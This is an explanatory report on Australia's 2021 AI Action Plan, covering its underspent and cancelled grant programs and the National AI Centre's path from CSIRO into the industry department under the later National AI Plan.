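# Australia's 2021 AI Action Plan and the National AI Centre

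## The 2021 AI Action Plan: what it promised and what was spent

Australia's AI Action Plan was the federal government's first national plan for artificial intelligence. Scott Morrison's Coalition government published it in June 2021, a month after setting aside $124.1 million for it in the 2021–22 Budget. (All sums are in Australian dollars, and Australian financial years run from July to June.) The money was for a National AI Centre to help businesses adopt AI, and for several grant and scholarship programs. The centre opened in December 2021 and is now the government's main source of guidance to business on adopting AI, but most of the grants were never paid out.

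The federal industry department (below, "the Department") wrote the plan and was to run the business grants. It was called the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources in 2021 and later became the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. CSIRO, the national science agency, took on the scholarships and the centre, which it housed in Data61, its data and digital research arm. When Anthony Albanese's Labor Party won the federal election in May 2022, the plan was less than a year old, and Labor inherited it from the previous government.

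The plan built on the AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary principles the government published in 2019 for anyone who designs or uses AI. Systems should benefit people, society and the environment, respect human-centred values and treat people fairly. They should protect privacy and security, work reliably and safely, and be open enough for people to understand when and how AI affects them. People should be able to contest an outcome, and someone should be accountable for it. Six companies, including Microsoft, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank, tested the principles in a pilot. *Australia's AI Action Plan* (Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, 2021) reports that officials developing the plan issued a discussion paper that drew nearly 90 public submissions, held workshops, and used ideas from a 2019 national AI summit.

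### Four focus areas, three kinds of measure

The Department arranged the plan under four focus areas: helping businesses develop and adopt AI, training and attracting specialists, applying AI to national problems such as health and the environment, and making Australia a leader in "responsible and inclusive AI". Within each area it sorted the government's activities into three kinds. The first, "AI direct measures", covered spending or work on AI itself. The second covered technology and digital skills programs that might involve AI, such as the $1.5 billion Modern Manufacturing Strategy. The third covered general policy settings, such as the research and development tax incentive, which gives more than $2.5 billion a year to over 11,000 businesses in every field.

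This arrangement made the plan look much larger than its budget. Most of the entries already existed, and some had little connection with AI, such as a wage subsidy for apprentices listed among the policies for growing AI talent. All the new spending was in the direct measures, which were to provide $65.8 million for businesses and regions, $33.7 million for national challenges and $24.7 million for talent. The Department listed no new funding for any direct measure on responsible AI.

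That focus area instead consisted mostly of work by officials. The Department undertook to publish case studies from the pilot of the AI Ethics Principles, to represent Australia in bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI and in the setting of technical standards, and to talk to businesses and the public about the benefits of AI. It also included wider reforms already under way, among them a review of the Privacy Act and a bill on sharing public-sector data. The one large sum, $42.4 million for up to 500 scholarships for women in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, was for an existing program that covered far more than AI. This seems inconsistent with the Department's own view that lack of trust was a major barrier to the use of AI.

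The only financial incentive to adopt the Ethics Principles came from the Department's national-challenge grants, whose winners it expected to apply the principles in their systems. It never launched the grant program, so the condition never applied to anyone. Moore's *Govt's AI Action Plan a "huge step in the right direction"* (2021) reports a different criticism from Nicholas Therkelsen-Terry, who ran the AI firm Max Kelsen. He thought the principles were sound at a very general level, but he saw nothing between them and thousands of pages of academic research to help a developer check that a system was reliable and safe. He believed very few AI programmers were consulting the principles.

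### The $124.1 million

Christian Porter, then the industry minister, listed the four components of the new money in a launch statement, *Action plan positions Australia to be a global leader in artificial intelligence* (2021). They add up to $124.2 million, which differs from the stated total because of rounding. The funding periods in the table come from a Budget summary by the trade magazine AdNews and from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Digital Economy Strategy 2022 Update* (2022).

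| Program | Budget | Funding period | Schedule in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre and four AI and Digital Capability Centres | $53.8m | Four years from 2021–22 | All five launched by June 2022 |
| AI Solutions to Build a Stronger Australia (national challenges) | $33.7m | Four years from 2021–22 | Grant rounds in 2021–22 and 2022–23 |
| Next Generation AI Graduates | $24.7m | Six years, to 2026–27 | At least 234 scholarships, in five cohorts starting by June 2024 |
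| Catalysing the AI Opportunity in Our Regions | $12.0m | Five years, to 2025–26 | Three yearly rounds of up to 12 grants |

The Capability Centres were to be a "front door" for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) that wanted to use AI but lacked the staff or equipment. Each would specialise in an application such as robotics or AI-assisted manufacturing, and would offer advice, training and introductions to researchers. In the national-challenge program, the government would set problems and companies would propose pilot projects to solve them. The companies would keep the intellectual property, and an agency could buy the finished product. The scholarships covered study from honours to doctoral level. Universities and industry would share the cost, and students would work on problems that companies had chosen.

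The regional program's $12 million budget was small for its ambitions. The Department offered up to 36 grants of $250,000 to $1 million each. Thirty-six grants would have averaged about $333,000, and twelve at the maximum would have used the whole budget. Therkelsen-Terry told Moore that $12 million would be "a drop in the ocean" for agriculture alone, though he hoped regional projects would attract money from other funds.

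Porter also said that the plan brought the government's investment in AI since 2018 to "almost half a billion dollars". Most of that total was for work the government had already funded. The plan's other direct measures with stated funding include more than $200 million in Australian Research Council grants, $43.7 million for joint projects between industry and researchers, $20 million for a Centre for Augmented Reasoning at the University of Adelaide, $19 million for medical research and $10 million for defence applications. With the new $124.1 million, these come to at least $417 million. The plan does not itemise the remainder.

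### Targets and yearly reports

The Department published "signs of success" for each program. The sign for the scholarships was that "there is a skilled AI talent pool in Australia". For the Capability Centres, it was that businesses "adopt, adapt, develop and export safe and secure AI technologies", with gains in productivity and jobs. The regional grants had the same sign with the word "regional" added. None of the signs had a baseline, a number or a date, so it is hard to see how anyone could have shown whether a program had met them. The only firm commitments were the numbers of centres, grants and scholarships and their starting years.

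The Department also promised to measure progress "where possible" and to report on the plan each year. It appears never to have published a separate report. The closest equivalent is the *Digital Economy Strategy 2022 Update*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published in March 2022, two months before the government that had made the promise left office. The update gave the plan a few paragraphs among dozens of other digital programs. It reported that the centre had opened and had a director, that officials were assessing the first regional applications, and that the first scholarship students would start in the second half of the year. It repeated the purpose of the Capability Centres without giving a date, and it mentioned the national-challenge grants only in a funding table.

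### Two years without a grant

By then the plan was already behind schedule. The government had budgeted more than $22 million for its first year, 2021–22. Early in 2022, Brookes reported in *Govt's 'AI Action Plan' is lacking action*, an article for the technology news site InnovationAus, that the Department had allocated $7.13 million of this, all of it to CSIRO. In October 2022, still only about a third of the money had been spent, and the centre and the scholarships were the only parts of the plan in operation.

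The regional program did not progress beyond a round of applications, which opened in January 2022 and closed on 21 February, according to CORE Hub's *Funding Opportunity* notice. By then the Department had halved the maximum grant, advertising between $250,000 and $500,000 in *Morrison Government supporting adoption of artificial intelligence in our regions*. An expert committee was to advise the minister, and Brookes expected the winners to be named around May, but the government never announced any.

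Applications for the Capability Centres opened later still, on 31 March 2022. Melissa Price, who had become science and technology minister the previous October, offered four grants of up to $11 million each. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *$44 million to build AI and digital capability centres*, applicants had to have at least one industry partner, build on an existing hub or university, and cover a quarter of the project's cost. The round was open for six weeks, Brookes reported in *Govt unveils AI capability centres plan a year after announcement*. It closed on 12 May, nine days before the election.

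Accounts of this program conflict on whether it opened and on its budget. *AI adoption centres finally unveiled* (How, 2024) says the Coalition's $44 million scheme "never opened". The centres were never established, but the application round did open. RDA Northern Inland, a regional development body, listed it in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Capability Centres Grants* with the same closing date that Brookes gave. In his earlier article, Brookes gave the budgets as $44.79 million for the National AI Centre and $9 million for the Capability Centres. The minister had announced $44 million for the Capability Centres, so the two figures were most likely swapped. If so, the National AI Centre's share of the plan was about $9.8 million over four years, or 8 per cent of the total.

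The largest grant program with its own Budget line, $33.7 million for national challenges, never opened for applications. The Department had said in early 2022 that an announcement would come by the end of June.

The loudest critic of the delay was the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies. Simon Bush, then its head of policy, warned in early 2022 that Australia's few AI and quantum specialists were leaving for jobs overseas while the Department still held the money. He also objected to the program's size and design. The AIIA had asked for roughly double the amount, and Bush wanted the money spent on turning research into products. He told Brookes that grants to SMEs and regional businesses were "really not going to shift the dial". The Department replied that it was meeting stakeholders regularly and moving "as quickly as possible while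 ensuring quality program design". When the Capability Centres finally appeared with commercialisation as an aim, Bush welcomed the change.

Labor, which had promised to audit its predecessor's spending, then held back the grants. Its first Budget, in October 2022, left the plan's funding in place while the government decided what to do with the programs. *AIIA urges govt to lift game on AI as industry frustration grows* (2023) records that the AIIA was again asking for the release of the grants in the months before the next Budget. Bush, by then chief executive, called the delay "disappointing". He was open to redesigning the plan and said that his members would rather win government contracts than grants.

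The Coalition took more than ten months after its Budget to invite applications for the Capability Centres, which left almost no time for a decision before the election. Labor inherited two closed rounds of applications and held them for a year.

### The May 2023 Budget

In May 2023, the Labor government cancelled *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Capability Centres Grants*, *Catalysing the Artificial Intelligence Opportunity in Our Regions Round 1* and the national-challenge program. In near-identical notices on the first two, it told applicants that it would no longer award grants and would "repurpose" the funding to better support the technology industry. The three programs had a combined budget of $89.7 million, or 72 per cent of the plan's $124.1 million, and had awarded no grants.

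The replacement was a Budget measure named *Growing Australia's Critical Technologies Industries*, worth $116.0 million over five years. Of this, $14.8 million was for a battery industry centre and the other $101.2 million for quantum technology and AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources divided the $101.2 million into three:

- $40.2 million for a Critical Technologies Challenge Program, with quantum projects as its initial focus
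- $19.8 million for an Australian Centre for Quantum Growth
- $41.2 million for the responsible use of AI, including the National AI Centre and a new $17 million program to help SMEs adopt AI

The challenge program closely resembles the cancelled one in design, but covers quantum technology instead of AI. The package added no money to the portfolio as a whole, because the government offset the full $116 million by redirecting funds within the portfolio, as Robyn Prior noted in the Parliamentary Library's review of the Budget.

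Press and industry reports at the time gave a much higher figure for AI. Brookes's *Govt backs quantum and AI industries with $101m* put it at nearly $76 million over the Budget's four-year forward estimates. That comprised just over $20 million in 2023–24, then $23.3 million, $19.5 million and $12.4 million in the following years. *Federal Budget measures for business*, by the employers' association Ai Group, gave $75.7 million. This amount cannot be part of the $101.2 million, because Brookes's yearly figures for the challenge program add up to $35.9 million and Ai Group listed the quantum centre at $18.5 million, which would bring the total to about $130 million.

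The $75.7 million most likely covered all AI initiatives in the Budget, including money that earlier Budgets had committed to continuing programs, while $41.2 million of it was for the new package. The $34.5 million difference equals the amount the 2021 plan had set aside for the centre and the AI scholarships, but this is probably a coincidence because CSIRO had already received some of that money.

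By comparing the new allocation with earlier ones, Brookes also calculated an "effective cut" of around $30 million to AI, which helped to pay for the quantum programs. Comparing whole programs gives a larger loss, $48.5 million, because the government cancelled $89.7 million of AI grants and replaced them with $41.2 million. The two figures probably differ because the original program budgets include money for years that had already passed. By either measure, AI lost funding in a Budget that the government presented as support for it. Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, said that Australia should be "at the forefront" of both AI and quantum technology.

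### The scholarships and the AI Adopt Centres

The scholarships were the only program besides the centre to survive. CSIRO ran them together with a twin scheme for other emerging technologies, such as robotics and quantum computing, which had a separate $22.6 million and a target of another 234 students. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, CSIRO had delivered two rounds when it invited partners for a third, for 2023–24, with a regional stream of up to $8 million. The original timetable had three cohorts starting by June 2023, so if each round produced one cohort, the program was running somewhat late. It still existed in December 2025, when the Albanese government published its own AI strategy, the National AI Plan. Austrade's *Australia launches National AI Plan to build a world-class AI industry* counts $47 million for the combined program among the plan's investments.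 The government has publicised the funding and rounds more than the students, and there seems to be no public count of how many took up a place, finished a degree or stayed to work in Australia.

The AI Adopt Program revived the idea behind the Capability Centres on a smaller scale. Husic opened the $17 million program in December 2023 to fund up to five centres, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources took applications until 29 January 2024. The centres were to serve SMEs that traded between states or abroad and worked in the priority sectors of the National Reconstruction Fund, the government's $15 billion industrial investment fund. Brookes, in *Govt gets moving on $17m plan for AI uptake centres*, described the program as the revival of an old plan with a narrower target. When Husic announced it again at a business summit, Jones pointed out in SmartCompany that it was neither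 new nor as generous as the Morrison version.

In May 2024 Husic named four operators, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed in *Free AI training and advice for small to medium businesses*. How gave the size of each grant, $16.3 million in all:

- Digital Transformation Australia, working through a robotics centre called the ARM Hub, received the maximum of $5 million to help manufacturers.
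- Redgrid, an energy technology company, received $4.2 million for regional SMEs in farming, forestry, fisheries and renewable energy.
- A consortium under the investment firm Boab AI received just under $4 million for training and mentoring in medical science, agriculture and low-emissions technology.
- elevenM, a privacy and cybersecurity consultancy, received $3.1 million for help with governance, including a software tool to guide SMEs through the life of an AI system.

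The funding terms had also become stricter. A Capability Centre could have drawn 75 per cent of its costs from the government, but an AI Adopt Centre can draw at most half, over four years, under the rules in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adopt Program*. Applicants would have had to contribute about $14.7 million alongside the $44 million on offer in 2022. The winners had to contribute at least $16.3 million alongside the $16.3 million awarded in 2024, so the operators' contribution rose slightly while government funding fell by more than 60 per cent.

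An InnovationAus article, *'New way of working' needed for industry and tech policy*, attributed the slow flow of money to industry to the change of government and the eventual "rebadging" of the plan. The main industry grants were not due to start until July 2024, about two years after the Capability Centres were due to be operating under the 2021 plan. In the same article, the AIIA warned of a high risk that the government would carry out its newer technology strategies poorly, and called for a new body to coordinate them. According to the ARM Hub, the National AI Centre now coordinates all four AI Adopt Centres under the National AI Plan, much as the 2021 plan intended it to coordinate the Capability Centres.

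## The National AI Centre inside CSIRO, 2021 to 2024

The National AI Centre was the first part of the AI Action Plan to open. Melissa Price, the science and technology minister, launched it inside Data61 on 14 December 2021, and CSIRO named Stela Solar the centre's first director. Solar was then Microsoft's global director of AI sales and strategy and had worked for the company in the United States for seven years. CSIRO (2021) announced that she would start in Sydney in late January 2022. Cheryl George, who had been recruiting partners for CSIRO's large research programs, became executive manager.

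### The mandate and its limits

According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*, the centre was to coordinate Australia's AI expertise, attract investment and specialists, and connect SMEs with "the talent, knowledge and tools to succeed". For nearly all its time in CSIRO, it did not have the Capability Centres to give small firms hands-on help, so it had to reach them through partners, events and publications.

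The centre had no regulatory powers. Briefing notes in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and ChatGPT* (2023) assign work on AI regulation to the industry department. They list the centre separately, under CSIRO, as a body that supports businesses with responsible AI practices.

The centre was not a research laboratory either, although Data61 employed many AI researchers. CSIRO's *Collaborating with the National AI Centre submission form* ruled out academic research with no direct benefit to businesses, as well as projects to develop, test or commercialise a product. Organisations that wanted to work with the centre had to contribute money, staff or other resources. A panel that included people from outside CSIRO met quarterly to score their proposals. Fit with the centre's priorities carried the most weight, at 30 per cent.

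These rules gave the centre a narrower role than its director had first described. In an interview with Trend (2021), Solar said the centre would help businesses "cross the chasm" between innovation and commercialisation. Under the rules, it could introduce a company to experts or partners but could not help bring the company's product to market.

### How much money the centre had

Early announcements greatly overstated the centre's budget. CSIRO's *2021-22 Federal Budget Statement* (2021) and Sadler's *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre* both put it at $53.8 million over four years. The Parliament of Australia's *Budget Review 2021–22 Index* confirms that this sum also covered the Capability Centres. The National AI Centre's likely share was about $9.8 million, or roughly $2.5 million a year.

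The lower estimate of the centre's budget, which averages $2.5 million a year, is very likely right. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the centre's existing funding for 2023–24 as $2.7 million in a brief for a Senate hearing in February 2024, later released under freedom of information law. The main budget papers do not settle the matter, because the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' *Portfolio Budget Statements 2021-22* (2021) put the AI Action Plan's money under the Department and list no new measures for CSIRO.

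Neither CSIRO nor the Department seems to have published how many staff the centre had. In 2021–22, CSIRO expected about $1.46 billion in income and an average of 5,414 staff, or about $270,000 per person. At that rate, $2.7 million would support ten people. The centre could probably have afforded a few more, because CSIRO's average includes the cost of laboratories and large research facilities, but the team would still have been very small for a national mandate.

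In the May 2023 Budget, the government committed $21.6 million to extend the centre, on top of existing funding. According to the Senate brief, the two totals for AI in that Budget differ by $34.5 million because one includes continuing money for the scholarships.

The centre's funding for the following year is less clear. In May 2024, iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) reported $21.6 million over four years for an advisory board and a "reshaped" centre inside the Department. This matches the 2023 commitment, so the two announcements may cover some of the same money.

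### Partners, think tanks and a directory

The centre had so little money of its own that it depended on other organisations. CSIRO's *Partner with the National AI Centre* describes two kinds of partner. A "foundation partner" invested alongside the centre and received credit across all its activities, while a "special projects partner" did so for particular projects. By March 2023 the foundation partners were Google and the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a think tank with business members. The amount each contributed does not seem to be public. Google had a commercial interest in the centre's work because it sells AI services to the kinds of business the centre was encouraging to adopt AI.

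The centre organised its early work around three themes and gave each a think tank of outside experts. The Design Institute of Australia's *Responsible AI Network and the DIA's Practice Note* describes them:

- AI at Scale dealt with moving from pilot projects to full use, and with the computing infrastructure this requires.
- Responsible AI dealt with principles, tools and practices that a business could apply.
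- AI for Diversity and Inclusion dealt with widening the range of people who work on AI.

The think tanks' leaders were Aurelie Jacquet, who chaired Australia's committee on AI standards, Didar Zowghi and Judy Slatyer.

One early publication, *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, collected practices and resources that businesses could use to apply the eight principles. It addressed Therkelsen-Terry's 2021 complaint that developers lacked practical help. The Department was still offering the publication to businesses in 2026.

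The centre also built the AI Ecosystem Discoverability Platform, an online directory of Australian AI companies that was free to join. The directory was a low-cost way to help businesses find AI suppliers and partners. In a survey for the centre, 30 per cent of AI service providers said they could not find suitable partners in Australia for some of their clients' needs. It is not known how many buyers found a supplier through the directory.

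The centre commissioned CSIRO researchers to study the industry more broadly. *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Hajkowicz, Bratanova and colleagues, 2023) was published in December 2023 during the country's first "AI Month", a program of events for business. The researchers counted 544 AI companies with headquarters in Australia (CSIRO, *Lifting the curtain on Australia's AI ecosystem*). They also found that Australia produced 1.6 per cent of the world's AI research but only 0.2 per cent of its AI patents (CSIRO, *Livestock medtech and horticulture key AI opportunities for Australia report finds*, 2023).

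The eightfold gap suggests that Australia was much better at AI research than at turning it into products, although patents are an imperfect measure because many software companies rely on secrecy or speed instead. The government offered little help with this. It had cancelled the Capability Centres seven months earlier, and the National AI Centre's rules excluded projects to commercialise a product.

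### The 2023 business survey

The survey that found the shortage of partners was the centre's first large piece of research. Forrester Consulting carried it out in late 2022, and the centre published the results in March 2023 as CSIRO's *Australia's AI ecosystem momentum*. Forrester surveyed 200 business and technology decision-makers and AI service providers online, and interviewed four more people. Decision-makers whose organisations had adopted AI reported that each initiative brought in an average of $361,315 in extra revenue and cut the time taken by existing processes by an average of 30 per cent.

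The revenue figure became the headline, and CSIRO's *New report from National AI Centre explores AI adoption by businesses* quotes Solar using it. The figure is weak evidence that AI would bring another business a similar return. It comes from AI adopters' estimates of the results of their own organisations' projects. Forrester had no comparison group of similar businesses without AI, so it could not tell how much of the revenue would have come anyway. A few large companies could also have raised the average, and the figure does not subtract what the projects cost.

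Respondents may also have had a reason to be optimistic. Just over half said the most important quality in an AI supplier was the ability to demonstrate a clear return, which they needed to secure further investment. Forrester defined AI very broadly, counting common tools for automating paperwork and monitoring computer networks. The figure shows that early adopters were pleased with their projects, but it would be a poor basis for an SME's budget.

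The answers about difficulties were more useful to the centre, because respondents knew their own problems better than they could know AI's effect on revenue. Decision-makers named security threats and poor data (59 per cent each) as leading barriers. The skills they found hardest to obtain were AI training (61 per cent), data management (60 per cent) and AI governance (59 per cent), which is the rules and oversight a company applies to its own systems. The centre launched a governance program the same month.

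### The Responsible AI Network

Husic launched the Responsible AI Network on 16 March 2023 at a summit the centre held in Sydney. Its purpose was to help companies use and build AI ethically and safely. The centre organised the network's advice under six "pillars": law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. CSIRO (2023) named nine "knowledge partners", which would supply most of the expertise:

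- three industry associations: the Australian Industry Group, the AIIA and the Tech Council of Australia
- CEDA, which was also a foundation partner
- three research bodies: Data61, the Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS)
- Standards Australia, which develops technical standards
- The Ethics Centre, a non-profit organisation that advises on ethical questions

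The alliance's partners included no consumer or worker groups, as Brookes pointed out in *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve*. The centre told him it was starting with businesses and looking for more partners. The omission mattered because the people a faulty AI system harms are often customers, job applicants or employees. Husic said at the time that AI "shouldn't be seen as just a business tool".

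Member businesses received guidance, tools, training modules and access to the partners' experts to help them reach a "base level" of responsible AI. Solar was particularly concerned about technical standards, which she expected to catch companies "by surprise". Standards Australia's *New network to boost responsible AI use by Australian industry* reported 17 published AI standards and 26 more in preparation, and announced a series of workshops. One of these, CSIRO's *Introduction to Standards for AI*, was a 60-minute webinar in which Jacquet and other specialists explained the main standards and took questions. It was a reasonable introduction for a manager new to the subject, but a company would need far more help to apply a standard to its own systems.

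A copy of CSIRO's *National Artificial Intelligence Centre* web page shows that a business could join by nominating itself on the sign-up form for the centre's newsletter. The business gave its size, sector and progress with AI, then ticked "yes" to joining. The form contained no commitment to follow the AI Ethics Principles or any other practice. A low barrier was sensible for a program aimed at inexperienced companies, but it meant that membership was no evidence of responsible conduct.

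UTS, one of the network's partners, called it "an important step" in a statement on the launch, but argued that Australia needed "much more than aspirational ethical principles", including clear legal protections that regulators vigorously enforced (UTS, 2023). Solar told Brookes that the network might eventually develop a voluntary code. The government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024, while the network continued to provide advice and training.

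### The "world-first" claim

CSIRO described the network as a "world-first cross-ecosystem program to support Australian companies", and Standards Australia repeated the claim in similar words. Neither named a foreign program for comparison. Read literally, the claim means little, because few other countries would set up a program to support Australian companies.

The Australian network was not the first to bring different sectors together to promote responsible AI. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 for much the same purpose. The Partnership has since reported 114 partner organisations in 18 countries, including companies, media organisations and civil society groups, so its membership is also wider than the Australian network's. The Australian program differed in having government funding and concentrating on ordinary businesses in one country. It may have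 been the first national program of exactly this kind, but CSIRO offered no evidence for that.

### The network since 2024

The network had grown only slightly when it moved into the Department with the centre in July 2024. CSIRO's *Responsible AI Network resources archive* shows a seventh pillar, design, by the middle of that year. By May 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *About the network*, all nine original partners remained and the Governance Institute of Australia had become the tenth. Three years after the launch, the partners still included no consumer or worker group.

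The network now mainly runs webinars with the partners, shares a calendar of events and maintains a library of publications. Much of the library supports the centre's newer guidance. The Governance Institute, for example, contributed a white paper on using the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Businesses can also use a self-assessment tool from the research firm Fifth Quadrant to compare their practices with those of others.

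There is little evidence of what the network has achieved. CSIRO and the Department have publicised its partners and resources, but neither seems to have published the number of member businesses or an evaluation of the program. Fifth Quadrant's Responsible AI Index tracks practices among Australian businesses in general, so an improvement in its scores could have many causes. To isolate the network's effect, the Department would need to compare members with similar businesses that had not joined, ideally starting before the members signed up.

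## The move into the industry department and the centre's place in government since 2024

In the May 2024 Budget, the government announced that the National AI Centre would leave CSIRO and become part of the Department. The decision belonged to a measure called Supporting Safe and Responsible AI, worth $39.9 million over five years from 2023–24. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), and iTnews both break the sum into three:

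- $21.6 million for a "reshaped" centre and a new AI advisory body
- $15.7 million over two years for policy work, including coordination between agencies and reviews of health, consumer and copyright law
- $2.6 million over three years for national security risks from AI

The government also told the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises on government technology, to write policies that would make government an "exemplar" in using AI. The agency received no extra money for this.

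### How much of the money was new

The $21.6 million was probably the money the government had already committed in 2023 to extending the centre, because the yearly figures in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Budget Statements 2024-25* (2024) look like a transfer. The statements separate "administered" payments, which the Department makes for the government, from "departmental" payments, which cover the Department's own operations. Money passed to CSIRO counts as administered.

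Under the AI measure, administered payments fell by $2.6 million in 2023–24, $6.4 million in each of the next two years and $6.2 million in 2026–27, a total of $21.6 million. Departmental payments rose by $33.1 million over five years. The table lists no reason, but the simplest explanation is that the government took the money set aside for CSIRO to run the centre and gave it to the Department to do the same job. The measure's net cost in the Department's accounts would then be only about $11.5 million. The 2023–24 cut came with less than seven weeks of that year left, which suggests that CSIRO had not received the first instalment of the extension.

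The funding averaged $8 million a year, according to Information Age. Simon Bush of the AIIA expressed "profound disappointment" and called it "negligible" beside what other governments were spending. The ACS's president, Helen McHugh, welcomed the money but wanted more help for businesses, governments and society to deal with AI. DIGI, which represents large technology companies including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, simply welcomed it. The three associations said little about where in government the centre belonged.

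### Why the government moved the centre

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25* page says the move was meant to integrate Australia's AI expertise across "policy development, programs and outreach". The centre would be the government's "flagship organisation" for engaging with industry. The budget statements add that the move would "better connect AI advice from across Australia with government". When the centre was in CSIRO, it dealt with businesses, while officials elsewhere worked on the rules. By May 2024 those officials were planning a safety standard and mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, so a team that already worked with companies would clearly be useful to them.

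The transfer, which took effect on 1 July 2024, brought the centre much closer to the minister. CSIRO is a statutory body with its own board and chief executive, and a minister can influence its direction but does not run its daily work. A department has no board, and its secretary answers directly to the minister. After the transfer, the centre's staff worked under the same secretary as the officials who advised on AI regulation, and the Department published the centre's guidance.

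Inside the Department, the centre can tell the people writing policy what it hears from businesses, and businesses can reasonably read its guidance as a statement of what the government expects. But the centre has lost some independence. It cannot easily publish findings that embarrass the government, and a minister can change its priorities without persuading a board. There is no public evidence that a minister has interfered with its work, but it no longer has the partial protection against interference that CSIRO's structure offered.

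The centre continued to publish research after it moved to the Department. Stefan Hajkowicz and Alexandra Bratanova, who led CSIRO's 2023 study of the AI industry, were the first two names on the centre's 2025 follow-up. They counted more than 1,500 AI companies, nearly three times the 544 in the first study, although part of the increase may be due to a different counting method.

### A second director from Microsoft

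Stela Solar left the centre on 15 November 2024, four and a half months after the transfer. How's *Gig guide* reported her departure without giving a reason. Solar wrote on LinkedIn that the centre's work had reached "millions of Australians and thousands of businesses", but neither CSIRO nor the Department seems to have published figures to support this. Husic thanked her and her team for helping to develop "Australia's first set of AI safety standards". The centre, which had begun by helping businesses apply principles written by others, was helping to write the government's own guidance by the time Solar left.

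Her successor, Lee Hickin, also came from Microsoft, where he had worked for 18 years over two periods. iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO* reported his appointment in 2025. Hickin was chief technology officer of Microsoft's Australian business from 2018 to 2023, then led its AI technology and policy work in Asia. His job at the centre covered AI policy and the adoption of AI by small businesses. Husic said that Hickin's experience of "shaping AI policies with government" helped make him an ideal choice. This fits the reason the government had given for the move. Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister after the May 2025 election.

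### The abandoned advisory body

The government intended the advisory body to be a permanent successor to its temporary AI Expert Group. It had appointed the group's 12 members in early 2024, for a term ending that June, to advise on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. Later that year, the Department told a Senate inquiry that the new body would build on the group's work. The new body's members would come from civil society, industry and universities, and would give independent advice on the opportunities and risks of AI.

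The government never appointed members to its proposed AI advisory body. In answers to questions from the Liberal senator Jane Hume, published in December 2025, the Department wrote that "appointments to the AI advisory body will not proceed". It would rely on "existing mechanisms and targeted consultations" and on a new AI Safety Institute. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025), which drew on reporting by InnovationAus, quotes a spokesperson for Ayres who said that "a more dynamic and responsible approach" had superseded the proposal. The spokesperson added that ministers would keep consulting a wide range of experts as needed.

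A minister who consults as needed can move faster than one who waits for a committee, and can choose people who know the subject. But the minister also chooses whom to ask and when, so critics may not be heard. The government could not have dropped members of a standing body from one question to the next. The AI Safety Institute does not replace such a body, because its job is to give the government its own technical expertise. Startup Daily noted that the institute has no formal standing structure for outside experts.

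Alex Hawke, the opposition's spokesman on industry and innovation, called the decision "a kick in the teeth for the Australian business community". He said the body was supposed to connect government and business, and he accused Ayres of turning AI into an industrial relations dispute by pushing for unions to help design workplace systems. Connecting government with business is mainly the National AI Centre's job, and the centre survived, which weakens his objection about business. Civil society and independent researchers had more to lose, since the centre's Responsible AI Network still has no consumer or worker group among its partners.

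The independent senator David Pocock came closer to raising that problem, though he was talking about the government's approach to AI in general. He warned of "huge, huge potential downsides to letting AI rip", accused the government of repeating "industry lines" and urged ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society. Ayres rejected the suggestion that the approach was light-touch. He said existing laws already applied to harm from AI and regulators were responsible for enforcing them in their own sectors.

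The government does not seem to have published how much of the $21.6 million it had intended for the advisory body, or what it did with that share, which the centre may have kept.

### The centre's job under the National AI Plan

The government published its new AI strategy in the same month. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) describes the centre as the "lead body" for helping industry gain the economic benefits of AI. The centre's audience, which was SMEs in the 2021 plan, now also includes not-for-profits, social enterprises and First Nations businesses. The government also put the AI Adopt Program under the centre, which gave the centre the link to local advisers it had lacked when it was part of CSIRO.

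Most of the centre's other tasks under the plan involve producing and distributing advice. It was to:

- build an online platform that brings together guidance, training and examples of AI in use
- create templates and other resources for not-for-profits with Infoxchange, an organisation that helps the sector with technology
- work with professional associations so that their members can take courses in responsible AI
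- publish a report on the value of AI literacy programs with Good Things Australia, a digital inclusion charity

By May 2026, the government had launched AI.gov.au, a website to help organisations plan for and use AI responsibly. It appears to be the promised platform.

The centre also helps to measure the National AI Plan's progress. The data the Department says it may use includes the centre's AI Adoption Tracker, which surveys businesses, and its report on the AI industry. Such data is an improvement on the 2021 plan's "signs of success". The National AI Plan reports that over a third of SMEs had adopted AI, and that adoption was 29 per cent among regional organisations and 40 per cent in the cities. But the government set no targets for these figures, so it is still unclear what would count as failure. It would also be better for someone other than the centre to judge its effect on adoption.

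The plan contained no new money for the centre. The Department counted "more than $460 million in existing funding" for AI, including $39.9 million to strengthen the AI ecosystem and expand the centre. The $39.9 million came from the 2024 Budget and included the money for the abandoned advisory body.

### The AI Safety Institute

Ayres announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025, a week before the plan. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* that Microsoft, trade unions and academics all welcomed it. Startup Daily reported that the institute would receive $29.9 million in the government's mid-year budget update. Like the centre, the institute is part of the Department, but the two have different subjects and audiences.

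The institute studies AI systems and advises the government. It tests what new models can do and looks for "upstream" risks, which arise from how developers build and train a system, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses it. It shares the results with ministers, regulators and similar institutes abroad. The centre advises businesses on how to use AI well. If a new model could help criminals write malicious software, for instance, the institute would assess the danger, while the centre would be more likely to advise a firm on checking a product before buying it.

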